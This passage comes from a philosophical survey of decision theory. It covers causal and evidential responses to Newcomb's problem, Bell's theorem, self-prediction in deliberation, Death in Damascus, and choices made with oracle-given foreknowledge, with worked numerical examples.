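Pr_R(D) ≤ Pr_R(H) ≤ Pr_N(H) ≤ Pr_N(not D) < Pr_R(D)

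Both verdicts together would require a number to be smaller than itself, so no theory of this kind can give both. Elga, a causal decision theorist, says he finds both verdicts appealing and does not decide what to give up.

### What causal decision theorists reply

James Joyce holds that the causalist's dominance argument applies to such a case only if the agent faces a real choice. As Kment reports his view, if the laws are deterministic, only one act is compatible with the facts, and the agent is not really choosing. She should therefore evaluate her options assuming that the laws are not deterministic. Joyce accepts that this favours Bet 1 when she is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true.

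This resembles the advice that the chooser in Newcomb's problem should consider only the case in which she is intervening, and it has the same drawback. Kment imagines someone who is nearly certain of determinism and must bet for or against it. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If she sets aside the possibility of determinism, she will bet against it to win the dollar.

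Elga gives some support to those who deny that his cases are genuine decisions. If the agent holds both H and D fixed, so that their probabilities are the same under either supposition, the two facts about H imply that Pr(D) ≤ Pr(H) and Pr(D) ≤ 1 − Pr(H). Pr(D) can then be at most 1/2, so an agent who considers D more likely than not cannot treat both the past and the laws as independent of her choice. But Elga notes that this could equally be a reason to give up theories based on supposition.

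In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) still treat the case as a decision, but propose that an agent should disregard an outcome of an act if she is certain that getting it by that act would violate the laws. Suzie then disregards winning $10 with Bet 1 and losing $10 with Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. This does not solve the problem of betting on the laws, for which Sandgren and Williamson propose two further changes in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One is to evaluate acts at impossible worlds, where the actual past and the actual laws both hold and the agent still acts otherwise. The other is to describe the decision with terms that pick out the same thing at every world.

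Kment replies with a case in which a coin with a 40% chance of landing heads was tossed yesterday, out of Suzie's sight. If she raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising her hand means that P is false, so she wins only with heads, which has probability 0.4. Lowering it means that P is true, so she wins with tails, which has probability 0.6. But she could win or lose with either act without violating a law of nature, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing. The rule gives "P or heads" a higher probability than "P and tails" and recommends raising her hand.

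Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions Elga's assumption that a causal decision theorist must treat both cases by subjunctive supposition from the same starting beliefs. Fusco treats the laws as a kind of predictor and relies on the fact that, under CDT, the values of an agent's options can change as she learns which one she is likely to choose. Elga had considered allowing different suppositions in the two cases, but warned that it is hard to specify in general which supposition to use for a given decision, especially if the decision combines elements of both cases.

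### Kment's weighted rule

Kment thinks an agent should accept every fact that her decision does not affect, including the past and the laws, and ask which option is best given those facts. Since she does not know all of them, she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. He regards reasoning about worlds in which those facts are different as wishful thinking, and he thinks causal decision theorists are wrong to ask how good the effects of an act would be.

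It follows that she should use EDT for the possibility that the unaffected facts determine her act and CDT for the possibility that they do not:

Value of a = w × (value of a under EDT, if determined) + (1 − w) × (value of a under CDT, if not determined)

Here w is her probability that the unaffected facts determine whether she does a, given that a is compatible with them. In betting on the past, Suzie is certain of determinism, so w is 1 and only the EDT value counts. Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

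In betting on the laws, the rule usually tells her to affirm D, but not always. Kment describes an agent who has three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|
| D is true, and the past and the laws determine that she denies it | 0.6 |
| D is true, and the past and the laws determine that she affirms it | 0.1 |
| D is false, and her act is a matter of chance | 0.3 |

Her probability for D is 0.7. To evaluate affirming D, she drops the hypothesis in the top row, which is incompatible with that act. This leaves a total probability of 0.4, of which 0.1 is on D being true, so affirming D is worth 1/4. To evaluate denying D, she drops the middle row. This leaves 0.9, of which 0.3 is on D being false, so denying D is worth 1/3. She should therefore deny D, even though she thinks it is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but people who object to CDT because it recommends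 betting against probable laws may disagree.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule recommends one-boxing to a chooser who is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act, even if the predictor sometimes errs. It recommends two-boxing to one who is certain that they do not. Between these extremes the answer depends on the details. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, a full box is as likely as an empty one, and she thinks herself equally likely to take one box or both. Let her credence in determination be d, and let it be independent of all this. Determination is compatible with a given act only half the time, so w = 0.5d / (1 − 0.5d):

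| Credence that her act is determined | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5 | $663,333 | $337,667 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing is better when w is above 1/980, which happens when d is above about 0.002, so an agent should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that her act is undetermined.

The rule treats an act that is determined very differently from one that is nearly determined. If she is certain that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 but determines neither, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more. If she becomes certain that the past determines her act, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more. Kment replies that her relevant beliefs change just as abruptly. As long as both acts are compatible with the facts, assuming that one-boxing is compatible gives her no evidence about what is in the box. Under determinism,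 one-boxing is compatible with the facts only if she does it, so the same assumption makes a full box 99% likely.

This explains how the jump arises, but the jump is still a problem. In Ahmed's version with chancy laws, nothing determines Suzie's act, so Kment's rule agrees with CDT and recommends the bet that loses 20 cents on average. The rule therefore removes the objection only when the laws are deterministic.

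### Free settings in Bell's theorem

Physicists also have to decide whether a choice is independent of its surroundings. Two particles leave a common source for distant laboratories, where each experimenter chooses a setting for her measurement. John Bell asked in 1964 whether a hidden state of the particles, λ, could explain the correlations between their results. His theorem relies on two assumptions. One is local causality: given λ, the result in one laboratory does not depend on the setting or the result in the other. The other is statistical independence, that λ is independent of the settings:

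Pr(λ | settings) = Pr(λ)

Together they limit how strong the correlations can be, and experiments routinely exceed the limit.

Statistical independence treats the settings as exogenous relative to λ, not as uncaused. For example, an experimenter could use measurements of the cosmic background radiation to choose them. Some physicists call statistical independence the "free will" assumption, but Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, avoids the name because he does not want to imply that free will is incompatible with determinism. He points out that CDT makes the same assumption about acts when it weights each dependency hypothesis by Pr(K) instead of Pr(K | A=a).

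He turns the parallel into a game. Alice and her friend Charlie, on opposite sides of the world, each have a long row of boxes. Each box has a red button and a green button, and pressing one releases a marble marked +1 or −1. For each pair of matching boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers. He then averages the products for each combination of colours and computes:

F = average(red, red) + average(red, green) + average(green, red) − average(green, green)

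Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8, or she can decline to play and take $1,000.

Suppose each box already contains a red and a green marble. Call the numbers on Alice's marbles r and g, and those on Charlie's r′ and g′. For one pair of boxes, the formula is r × (r′ + g′) + g × (r′ − g′). One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. So if the numbers are independent of which buttons people press, F should not exceed 2, apart from chance variation. Yet F always comes out near 2.83, and almost everyone who plays wins. The host explains that the boxes predicted which buttons the players would press, and that the numbers on the marbles match those predictions.

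Alice cannot change the numbers by pressing a button. Under CDT she ignores the correlation between her choices and the numbers, expects F to be at most 2, and takes the $1,000. Under EDT she takes the correlation into account and plays.

Pairs of entangled particles, whose results quantum mechanics predicts to be correlated in this way, can replace the boxes in a real laboratory. CDT's advice then depends on what causes the correlations, about which physicists disagree:

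| Causal hypothesis | Highest F that CDT allows |
|---|---|
| Superdeterminism: the hidden state is correlated with the settings, without backward causation | 2 |
| The correlations have no causal explanation | 2, on Cavalcanti's reading |
| Causes act across the distance between the laboratories | 2.83 |
| The settings affect the earlier hidden state | 2.83 |

Superdeterminism corresponds most closely to the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Few physicists take it seriously, because it seems to require a conspiracy between the particles and whatever selects the settings. Cavalcanti argues that even a small credence ε in the hypotheses that limit F to 2 causes a problem. The expected value of F is then at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε), so the host can set the winning mark between that figure and the value experiments produce.

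This step does not work as it stands. Alice's winnings depend on whether F passes the mark, not on its expected value, and whichever hypothesis is true holds for every pair of particles. If ε is 0.01, CDT gives her a 99% chance of winning, so playing is worth $990,000 and she should play. The host could still make her decline by raising the sure payment above $990,000. CDT and quantum mechanics therefore still disagree, but for a small ε they do so only when the sure payment is nearly as large as the prize.

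The experiments show that statistical independence and local causality cannot both hold, but not which one fails. A physicist who is certain that the settings are independent and that causes act at a distance can follow CDT and still bet according to the predictions of quantum mechanics. The game is a problem for CDT only if the bettor gives some credence to superdeterminism or thinks the correlations have no causes.

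The host must also keep the numbers secret. In the game, opening a box destroys its marbles, and pressing one button destroys the other marble. Cavalcanti explains that if Alice could find out which button the boxes had predicted, she could press the other one. She would need no special freedom to do this, since a simple deterministic program could follow the same rule.

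## Can an agent model her own choice while making it?

The chooser in Newcomb's problem knows her habits and background and often notices which way she is leaning, so she could try to forecast her own choice. In the worked example, she is already 50% confident that she will take one box, because she thinks the two dispositions are equally likely. Some philosophers think she should not assign a probability to her own choice while she is deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977. Isaac Levi also defended it, summing it up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

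If they are right, there is a new reason to leave out the arrow from C to A. The factor for her act, Pr(A | C), determines Pr(A) together with Pr(C). If she must not assign a probability to A, she has to drop that factor, which leaves the formula for do(A=a). The graph would then have no arrow into the choice, even if the choice has causes, because she could not assign the choice a probability.

### Betting on one's own act

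In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi distinguishes two theses. The weak one is that an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain which she will take. The strong one is that she should not assign a probability to taking any of them.

The main argument for the strong thesis is about bets. Many theorists measure a person's confidence by the highest price she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if she is right. Somebody who would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket on rain is 70% confident of rain. Now suppose a diner values red wine at $10 and white at $6. Before she orders, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she orders red, at a price of 90 cents. She has four options:

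| | Buys the ticket | Refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders red | $10.10 | $10.00 |
| Orders white | $5.10 | $6.00 |

At any ticket price below $1, she does best to buy the ticket and order red. By this measure, her confidence that she will order red is 1, even if she felt undecided when the offer came. A 90-cent ticket that paid $10 on white would also be worth buying, because white with the ticket comes to $15.10, but she would then order white instead of red. Spohn concluded that a person's willingness to bet on her own act depends on what she would gain, not on the odds.

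Levi argues further that if betting rates are degrees of belief, the diner is certain she will order red, so by the weak thesis white is no longer one of her options. Principles of rational choice are supposed to narrow down the available options, and here they would have nothing to exclude. Levi avoids this result by giving up probabilities for the agent's own choices. He claims only that they are useless in deliberation if she can't use them to calculate expected values, not that having them is incoherent.

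Rabinowicz (2002) disputes the argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* He argues that the diner's willingness to buy the ticket and order red does not show that she would buy the ticket on its own. If she doubts at all that she will order red afterwards, she may not want to pay 99 cents for a chance of $1. Levi replies that if she controls what she orders, she can choose to buy the ticket and order red, and has no room for doubt, and that if she doesn't control it, she is not deliberating about it.

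Rabinowicz also argues that a bet cannot measure someone's confidence in an event if the bet itself affects the event. This makes the probability hard to measure but does not show that it doesn't exist. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, agrees and gives the example of falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would probably lie awake.

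Hájek has other objections. An agent may be certain that she will choose rationally and still need time to work out which option is rational, and until then she is unsure what she will do. The strong thesis also implies that her probabilities vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, though she may have learned nothing at either moment. The thesis also conflicts with Stern's Chance Transparency, since an agent who is certain that her chance of one-boxing is 0.7 should presumably be 70% confident that she will one-box.

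The ban also spreads to other propositions. Someone who believes that her twin will choose as she does could not have a probability for the twin's choice. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, it spreads to the contents of the box:

Pr(B=full) = 0.99 × Pr(A=1) + 0.01 × Pr(A=2)

If an agent cannot assign a probability to her own act while deliberating, she cannot assign one to the box being full either, because any definite probability for a full box fixes a probability for her act. Hájek points out that causal decision theory then cannot assign values to her options. She could still reason by dominance in Newcomb's problem, but many other decisions have no dominant option.

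### Ramsey's ultimate contingency

The strong thesis would not by itself justify two-boxing. EDT uses the probability of a full box given each act, and an agent can have conditional probabilities without having a probability for the condition, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey noted in 1929. A chooser with no probability for either act can still hold that the box is 99% likely to be full if she takes it alone and 1% likely if she takes both. Under EDT, she should take one box.

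To rule this out, she needs the stronger claim that her choice is not evidence about anything already settled. Ramsey also made this claim. He thought that a person's present volition is irrelevant, for her, to any past event, although other people, and she herself later, can treat it as a sign of the past. He called present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". If he was right, the chooser should treat A as independent of C and P, just as if she were intervening, while everyone else treats it as an effect of C. This view is compatible with her choice having causes, and even with determinism.

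Ramsey's view is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the chooser takes only the opaque box and waits a minute before opening it. On Ramsey's view, she may now treat her choice as evidence because it is in the past, so she should be 99% confident of finding the million. She could foresee this while deciding. A defender of Ramsey has to explain why the chooser should ignore an inference that she knows will be correct a minute later.

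### Jeffrey's doubt and Joyce's answer

Richard Jeffrey wanted a decision theory without causal notions, and Newcomb's problem seemed to be a counterexample. He later argued that people who face such problems are not making decisions at all. They have so much evidence about how their acts correlate with states of the world that they can't regard their choices as causes of what happens, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely. If he is right, Newcomb's problem is no objection to EDT, because it doesn't involve a decision.

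Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that Jeffrey overlooked evidence that the agent herself creates. Her beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. In Joyce's model, which owes much to the philosopher David Velleman, she makes a decision by becoming certain that she has made it. Because such a belief is self-fulfilling, she has more evidence for it as it grows stronger.

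Suppose a chooser knows that 90% of people like her take one box, and she starts out 90% confident that she will too. As she compares the options, two-boxing comes to seem better, and her confidence that she will take both rises to 1. Because this belief helps to cause the act, it isn't wishful thinking, as it would be if it had no effect. The statistics were good evidence, but she now has better evidence. Joyce argues that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand, which he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. He concludes that Newcomb problems are decisions and do refute EDT.

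The thesis seems to give a two-boxer less than this. At the start, the chooser's probability for a full box was 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. Once she is certain that she will take both boxes, it falls to 0.01, unless she has reason to think that the predictor is wrong about her. Her decision outweighs the statistics about what people like her choose, but not the predictor's record. An evidential decision theorist can accept that she is free to become certain of either act and point out that if she were certain of one-boxing, she would be 99% confident of the million. Joyce's reply is therefore a better answer to Jeffrey's doubt that she is deciding than to the advice to take one box.

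### A belief or an intention?

Joyce presents himself as an opponent of Levi because he thinks deliberation requires beliefs about one's own acts. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the disagreement is mostly about words. Ramsey held that a deliberating agent can make "I will take both boxes" true or false, and is not trying to discover which it is. He would call her state of mind an intention. Joyce calls it a belief, but says it is radically unlike other beliefs because earlier evidence does not constrain it. On both accounts, she does not make up her mind by working out what she will probably do.

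Liu and Price explain this by what philosophers call transparency. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather, not her own mind. If you ask her what she is going to do now, she thinks about what there is reason to do. She can also learn about herself from her past behavior, as an observer would, but she sets that method aside while she deliberates.

They add that whether the strong thesis is true depends on what counts as an agent. They imagine a man whose phone assistant predicts his choices from his restaurant bookings and purchases. The man and the phone together assign a probability to what he is about to do, even if the man alone assigns none.

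A person can also predict what she will do without having decided to do it. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a volunteer's thoughts, and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and predicts that she will go, although she has not decided to.

Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty about one's own acts, which comes from lacking knowledge, from agentive uncertainty, which comes from not yet having decided. People often can't tell which kind they face. Suppose someone plans to go to the gym twice a week. If keeping to the plan is up to her, she should buy the annual membership. If she should view her future self as she would any other beginner, she should pay by the visit, because most beginners give up.

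Hansson thinks the same contrast explains Newcomb's problem. Taking one box makes sense if you treat the problem as a question of knowledge, and taking both makes sense if you see yourself as still able to choose either option. But a compatibilist who takes one box also sees herself as able to choose either option.

### Death in Damascus

CDT recommends two-boxing however confident the chooser is that she will do it. In Death in Damascus, a story that Gibbard and Harper adapted for decision theory, CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects himself to do. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. The city was written in Death's book weeks ago, based on highly reliable predictions, and the man will die if he is there. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. If he decides on Aleppo, he has good reason to think that Death will be waiting there, so he will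 wish to stay, but if he then decides to stay, he has equally good reason to leave.

Let survival be worth 100 to him, let the ride cost 8, and let the book be right 90% of the time about people who go to each city. If x is his probability that he will go to Aleppo, then:

Pr(Death in Aleppo) = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

Value of Aleppo = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 8 = 82 − 80x

Value of Damascus = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 10 + 80x

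These are the values under CDT. The more confident he is that he will go to Aleppo, the worse Aleppo looks. Under EDT, the values don't depend on how confident he is. He has a 10% chance of surviving in either city, so Aleppo is worth 2 and Damascus 10, and he should stay in Damascus.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process with many steps. At each step the agent calculates the expected value of each option from his current probabilities. He then raises his probability for any option that is better than the average he currently expects, and calculates again. One rule of this kind uses G, the amount by which the better option exceeds that average. If Aleppo is the better option, the new probability of going there is:

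New x = (100x + G) / (100 + G)

A number larger than 100 would make him change his mind more slowly. Suppose he starts out inclined to stay, with x = 0.2. Aleppo is then worth 66 and Damascus 26. The average is 0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 26 = 34, so G is 32 and x rises to 52/132, or about 0.394. The next steps are:

| | Probability that he goes to Aleppo | Probability that Death is there | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
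|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.260 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| After one step | 0.394 | 0.415 | 50.5 | 41.5 |
| After two steps | 0.425 | 0.440 | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| After three steps | 0.438 | 0.450 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| Equilibrium | 0.450 | 0.460 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

At 0.45 the two cities are equally good, so he has no reason to change his mind further. If he had started inclined towards Aleppo, he would have approached the same figure from above. Without the cost of the ride, the equilibrium would be exactly 0.5.

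Within each step, the man sets his act by intervention twice, once to each city, using the same probability for Death's whereabouts both times. Between steps, he makes no intervention and treats the change in his inclination as evidence about his disposition C, and therefore about the book's entry. His opinion of the entry changes, though the entry itself does not. If he treated the new inclination as an intervention too, his probability that Death is in Aleppo would stay at 0.26, and he would ride off at once because Aleppo was better by 40. The method therefore needs the arrow from C to A between steps, though it deletes that arrow within them. It also needs the probabilities that Spohn and Levi reject.

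A causal decision theorist must explain why the man shouldn't simply act on the first row of the table. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes Joyce's principle of Full Information, under which an agent should act on his estimates only if they account for all freely available evidence relevant to what his acts would cause. The man's own inclination is freely available evidence about where Death will be. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting his decision. If the man set off for Aleppo at the first step, he could foresee wishing he had stayed.

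What he should do at the equilibrium is less clear. *Dynamic deliberation* interprets the probabilities there as the best estimate of what he would do if he had to choose in that state. Arntzenius counts the state itself as a "mixed decision". Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

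Schwarz raises a different problem, in which Death is right only 60% of the time, but Death's sister is watching and will kill anyone who ends up unsure what he will do. It seems the man should pick a city and take his 40% chance, but once he picks either city, the other will look better, so neither choice is stable. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions should cover this case.

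At the equilibrium, the man is also optimistic about his prospects. He thinks he would survive with probability 0.54 in Aleppo and 0.46 in Damascus, yet nine in ten people in his position die. A one-boxer will object to these figures, as to the $501,000 in Newcomb's problem, because they rely on cases where the prediction is wrong.

### An agent who defies the forecast

The man in Damascus can only guess what the book says. Now suppose the predictor announces her forecast to an agent who always does the opposite. Write 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. If the forecast is always right and the agent always defies it, two equations must hold:

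P = A

A = 1 − P

Substituting P = A into the second equation gives A = 1 − A, so A would have to be 1/2. That is not one of her options, so the equations have no joint solution. On the graph, the announcement gives an arrow from P to A, and the equation P = A gives an arrow from A to P, so they form a loop.

Setting A restores a solution. Under do(A=1), the equation A = 1 − P disappears, and P = A gives P = 1. Under do(A=0), P is 0. But the deleted equation is what made her defiant. The solution under do(A=1) describes someone who hears that she will take one box and then takes it, which this agent never does. Setting P also gives a solution, but it makes the predictor inaccurate. Under do(P=1), the forecast is that she will take one box, and she takes both.

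An obedient agent, whose equation is A = P, creates the opposite difficulty. Both "one box" and "two boxes" would be correct forecasts, so the equations do not determine which one the predictor will announce.

A forecast made before the act cannot take the act as its input unless a signal travels back in time. The predictor must use something earlier, such as the disposition C. The equations are then P = f(C) and A = 1 − P. They contain no loop, and for each value of C they have exactly one solution, in which the forecast is wrong. A predictor who simulated the agent could test both announcements in advance and would find that neither comes true. She could still predict correctly by keeping the forecast to herself, or by announcing "two boxes" and secretly writing down "one box".

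*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that a free agent will sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about her and her situation, and even if she does not randomise. The example of the defiant agent supports only a narrower claim, that nobody can announce a correct yes-or-no forecast to her. Someone who knows her rule and what she will hear can still predict her perfectly.

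The predictor could also announce a probability p that the agent will take one box. If the agent responds by taking one box with probability 1 − p, an announcement of p = 0.5 is correct. The equilibrium in Damascus is the same kind of fixed point, because a state of indecision can satisfy a condition that neither definite act satisfies.

### Self-reference without a loop

A standard causal graph can represent an agent who thinks about her own choice, even though the graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Her belief about the act comes before the act, and a belief can be about an act without an arrow from the act back to the belief. Joyce's self-fulfilling belief needs only an arrow from the belief to the act, and Spohn's reflexive graphs likewise place the decision situation before the act.

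A causal model can also represent deliberation in steps if each step has its own variable. In the Damascus example, C influences the man's first inclination, which determines his first estimate of where Death will be. That estimate influences his second inclination, and so on until he acts. The apparent circle is a sequence in which each opinion affects the next one and never itself. Liu and Price mention Haim Gaifman's argument that classical theories of subjective probability should exclude probabilities for one's own acts because they involve circles that no one can rationally justify. Giving each step its own variable removes the causal circle but does not show that the agent is justified in revising her opinions by a particular rule.

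An acyclic graph cannot represent a forecast that depends on the same act it influences. It can include the announcement and the agent's response, but the modeller then has to work out how accurate the forecast is instead of assuming it is always right. An arrow also does not represent the requirement that deliberation end in equilibrium. The graph can show the man's probability approaching 0.45, but the equilibrium is a condition on the whole sequence.

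Adding these steps to the graph does not turn the choice into an intervention, because the agent's first inclination still depends on C and each later inclination depends on the previous one.

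## Choosing with evidence about what the choice will cause

Glymour and Meek's argument for two-boxing works only for an agent who has no exotic evidence, meaning evidence about something that her choice will affect. Philosophers usually imagine such evidence coming from oracles, crystal balls or time travellers. When an agent has it, even an intervention can be informative about things it cannot affect.

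### Two causes of one effect

A collider is a common effect of two variables, the point on a causal graph where two arrows meet. In one of Stern's examples, Fiona eats lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another, and the two have separate suppliers. Suppose each has a 10% chance of serving bad food, and Fiona falls ill if either does. Normally, learning whether the lunch was bad wouldn't change her probability that the dinner was bad. But once she is ill, that probability is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. It rises to 1 if she then learns that the lunch was fine, and falls to 0.1 if she learns that it was bad. Neither meal's quality influences the other's, and they have no common cause, so they are correlated for Fiona only because she knows about their common effect, her illness.

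A collider causes no trouble for an interventionist if the choice does not affect it. Stern imagines a planet where one gene makes people short and inclined to smoke, and another makes them short and prone to lung cancer. Muggsy dislikes smoking, dreads cancer, and knows that he is short. Smoking would be evidence that he has the smoking gene, which would explain his height and so make the cancer gene less likely. Under EDT he therefore has a reason to smoke, although smoking does not prevent cancer. If his choice is an intervention, it is not evidence about either gene, so he no longer has this reason to smoke.

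### The underweight baby

The intervention no longer helps when the collider is an effect of the choice. In Stern's birthweight problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause low birthweight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous to the baby. The question is whether she should start smoking, which she would find a bit unpleasant.

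Stern gives no figures. The following ones are invented for illustration and are not medical estimates:

- One baby in ten has the genetic condition, and all of these babies are underweight.
- Of the other babies, 50% are underweight if the mother smokes and 10% if she does not.
- Of the underweight babies, 40% of those with the condition die, and 2% of those without it.

Let an intervention determine whether she smokes. Before the oracle speaks, the probability of the condition is 0.1 whichever act the intervention selects. The probability of low weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if she smokes and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if she abstains. Once she knows that the baby will be underweight, the probabilities of the condition are:

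Pr(condition | underweight, intervention to smoke) = 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.18

Pr(condition | underweight, intervention to abstain) = 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53

The baby's chance of survival is then about 91% if she smokes and 78% if she abstains. Intervening to smoke is now evidence that the baby doesn't have the genetic condition, because smoking is a less dangerous explanation for the low weight. If she follows EDT's rule and treats her options as interventions, she should smoke. But smoking cannot remove the condition from a baby who has it, and it makes low weight more likely in a baby who does not.

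A similar correlation appears in real records. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. Stern, following Pearl, attributes this "birth weight paradox" to a collider.

The same problem arises without smoking or genes in Fallen Door, an example that Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. A woman's crystal ball shows her door lying on the porch tomorrow morning. If she kicks it down herself, which would give her a sore foot, the probability that the burglar chose her house is only about 1 in 1,000, but that probability is much higher if she leaves the door alone. Kicking the door has no effect on which house the burglar picks, so causal reasoning favours leaving it alone. Stern takes no stand on whether that is the right advice.

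### Changing how the news enters the model

Hitchcock extended Glymour and Meek's approach to cover decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers. In his method, the agent first sets her act by intervention and then conditions on what she has foreseen.

Stern illustrates the advantage of Hitchcock's order, intervening before conditioning, with a man who would enjoy smoking. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle has told him that his lungs will blacken. If he conditions on this news before intervening, it describes only what will happen if he doesn't intervene, so abstaining still seems to protect his lungs. If he intervenes first, he supposes that he abstains and that his lungs blacken anyway. Smoking then makes no further difference to his risk of cancer, so he should smoke.

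But the pregnant woman follows the same order when she sets her act and then conditions on the baby's weight. This produces the figures of 0.18 and 0.53, which give her a reason to smoke.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern proposes treating the news as an intervention too. The woman conditions on an intervention that makes the baby underweight, independently of her smoking and the baby's genes, instead of on the fact that the baby is underweight. The probability of the condition is then 0.1 whether or not she smokes, so she has no reason to put up with smoking. The method always removes this kind of correlation, because an intervention on the weight has no causes in the graph and so cannot be a collider.

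The oracle told her only that the baby will be underweight, not that it will be underweight for reasons unrelated to her choice. Stern agrees that she should not believe the stronger claim. He holds that a choice is genuine only if it gives no evidence about anything the agent already has evidence about, a condition close to Ramsey's conception of choice. On this view, while deliberating she should ignore the possibility that her smoking will be the reason the baby is underweight. He admits that this may begin a new argument against CDT, since a causal theorist who wants these verdicts may have to stop conditioning on exactly what she has learned.

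The method also has a more ordinary use. Suppose a scan shows that a patient's lungs are already black, but her only model, from a journal article, includes just their future state. She can infer that they will still be black. Stern points out that treating this prediction as an intervention gives her the right beliefs as well as the right choice, because the present state of her lungs fixes their future state whatever she decides.

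### Is foreknowledge a new problem for CDT?

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that CDT needs neither remedy. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future that future events have caused. On his version of CDT, the agent conditions on all her evidence, including the foreknowledge, and then asks what each act would bring about. The three methods differ over the underweight baby. For CDT, suppose the woman initially thinks she is equally likely to smoke or abstain:

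| Method | Probability of the condition if she smokes | If she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Set the act, then condition on the news (Hitchcock) | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Set both the act and the baby's weight (Stern) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Condition on the news, then suppose the act (CDT) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The CDT figure is 0.1 divided by 0.37, the overall probability of low weight. The figure would change if she became more confident that she would choose one of the acts, but it would always be the same in both columns. CDT therefore gives the causal verdict without treating her choice as an intervention or altering what the oracle said.

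In Gallow's case against Hitchcock, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and an oracle tells you that the gift you choose will contain the toy. Before the oracle spoke, all four combinations of toy and sticker were equally likely. Under Hitchcock's rule, you first set your act and then use the oracle's news, so you are certain to get the toy if you choose your own gift and the coal if you choose your sister's. You should therefore put the sticker on your own gift. Under CDT, the probability that you get the toy is 1/2 for both acts, so it does not matter where you put the sticker.

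Many people feel it does matter. Gallow asks them to imagine that putting the sticker on your own gift costs $90. An onlooker who could see inside both gifts would think you were wasting your money, whatever the gifts contained. He compares this with a case in which two boxes each contain $100 if a predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 each if he foresaw that you would take the right one. Hitchcock agrees with CDT that neither box is the better choice. Gallow thinks a causal theorist should treat the sticker in the same way, since in both cases you control only what you have reason to believe. This does not trouble an evidential decision theorist, who will take the left box and put the sticker on her own gift.

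Gallow grants that other cases are harder. Suppose someone is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and an oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. If her probability of winning is the coin's chance of heads, the bet is worth $25 whatever the oracle says, and CDT gives the terrible advice to take it. Gallow blames this on a mistaken account of what would happen if she bet, not on foreknowledge. The bet does not affect the coin, so she should hold the result fixed, which makes the bet worth −$50.

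In another of his cases, the act does affect the foreseen result. An agent must flip a black coin or a white one. The black coin has a 2/3 chance of heads and wins her $90 on heads but loses $90 on tails. No money depends on the white coin, which has a 2/3 chance of tails. The oracle tells her that whichever coin she flips will land tails. If she in fact flips black, she loses $90. If she flips white, the oracle's news was about the white coin, and flipping black would have been worth 2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30. Let x be her probability of flipping black:

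Value of flipping black = −$90x + $30(1 − x) = $30 − $120x

Flipping white is worth $0. Under CDT she should flip black if x is below 0.25 and white if it is above, so becoming confident that she will make either choice gives her a reason to make the other. The man in Damascus had the same problem, although his case involved no oracle. Gallow regards this instability as a real but long-standing fault in CDT.

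### When the news depends on the choice

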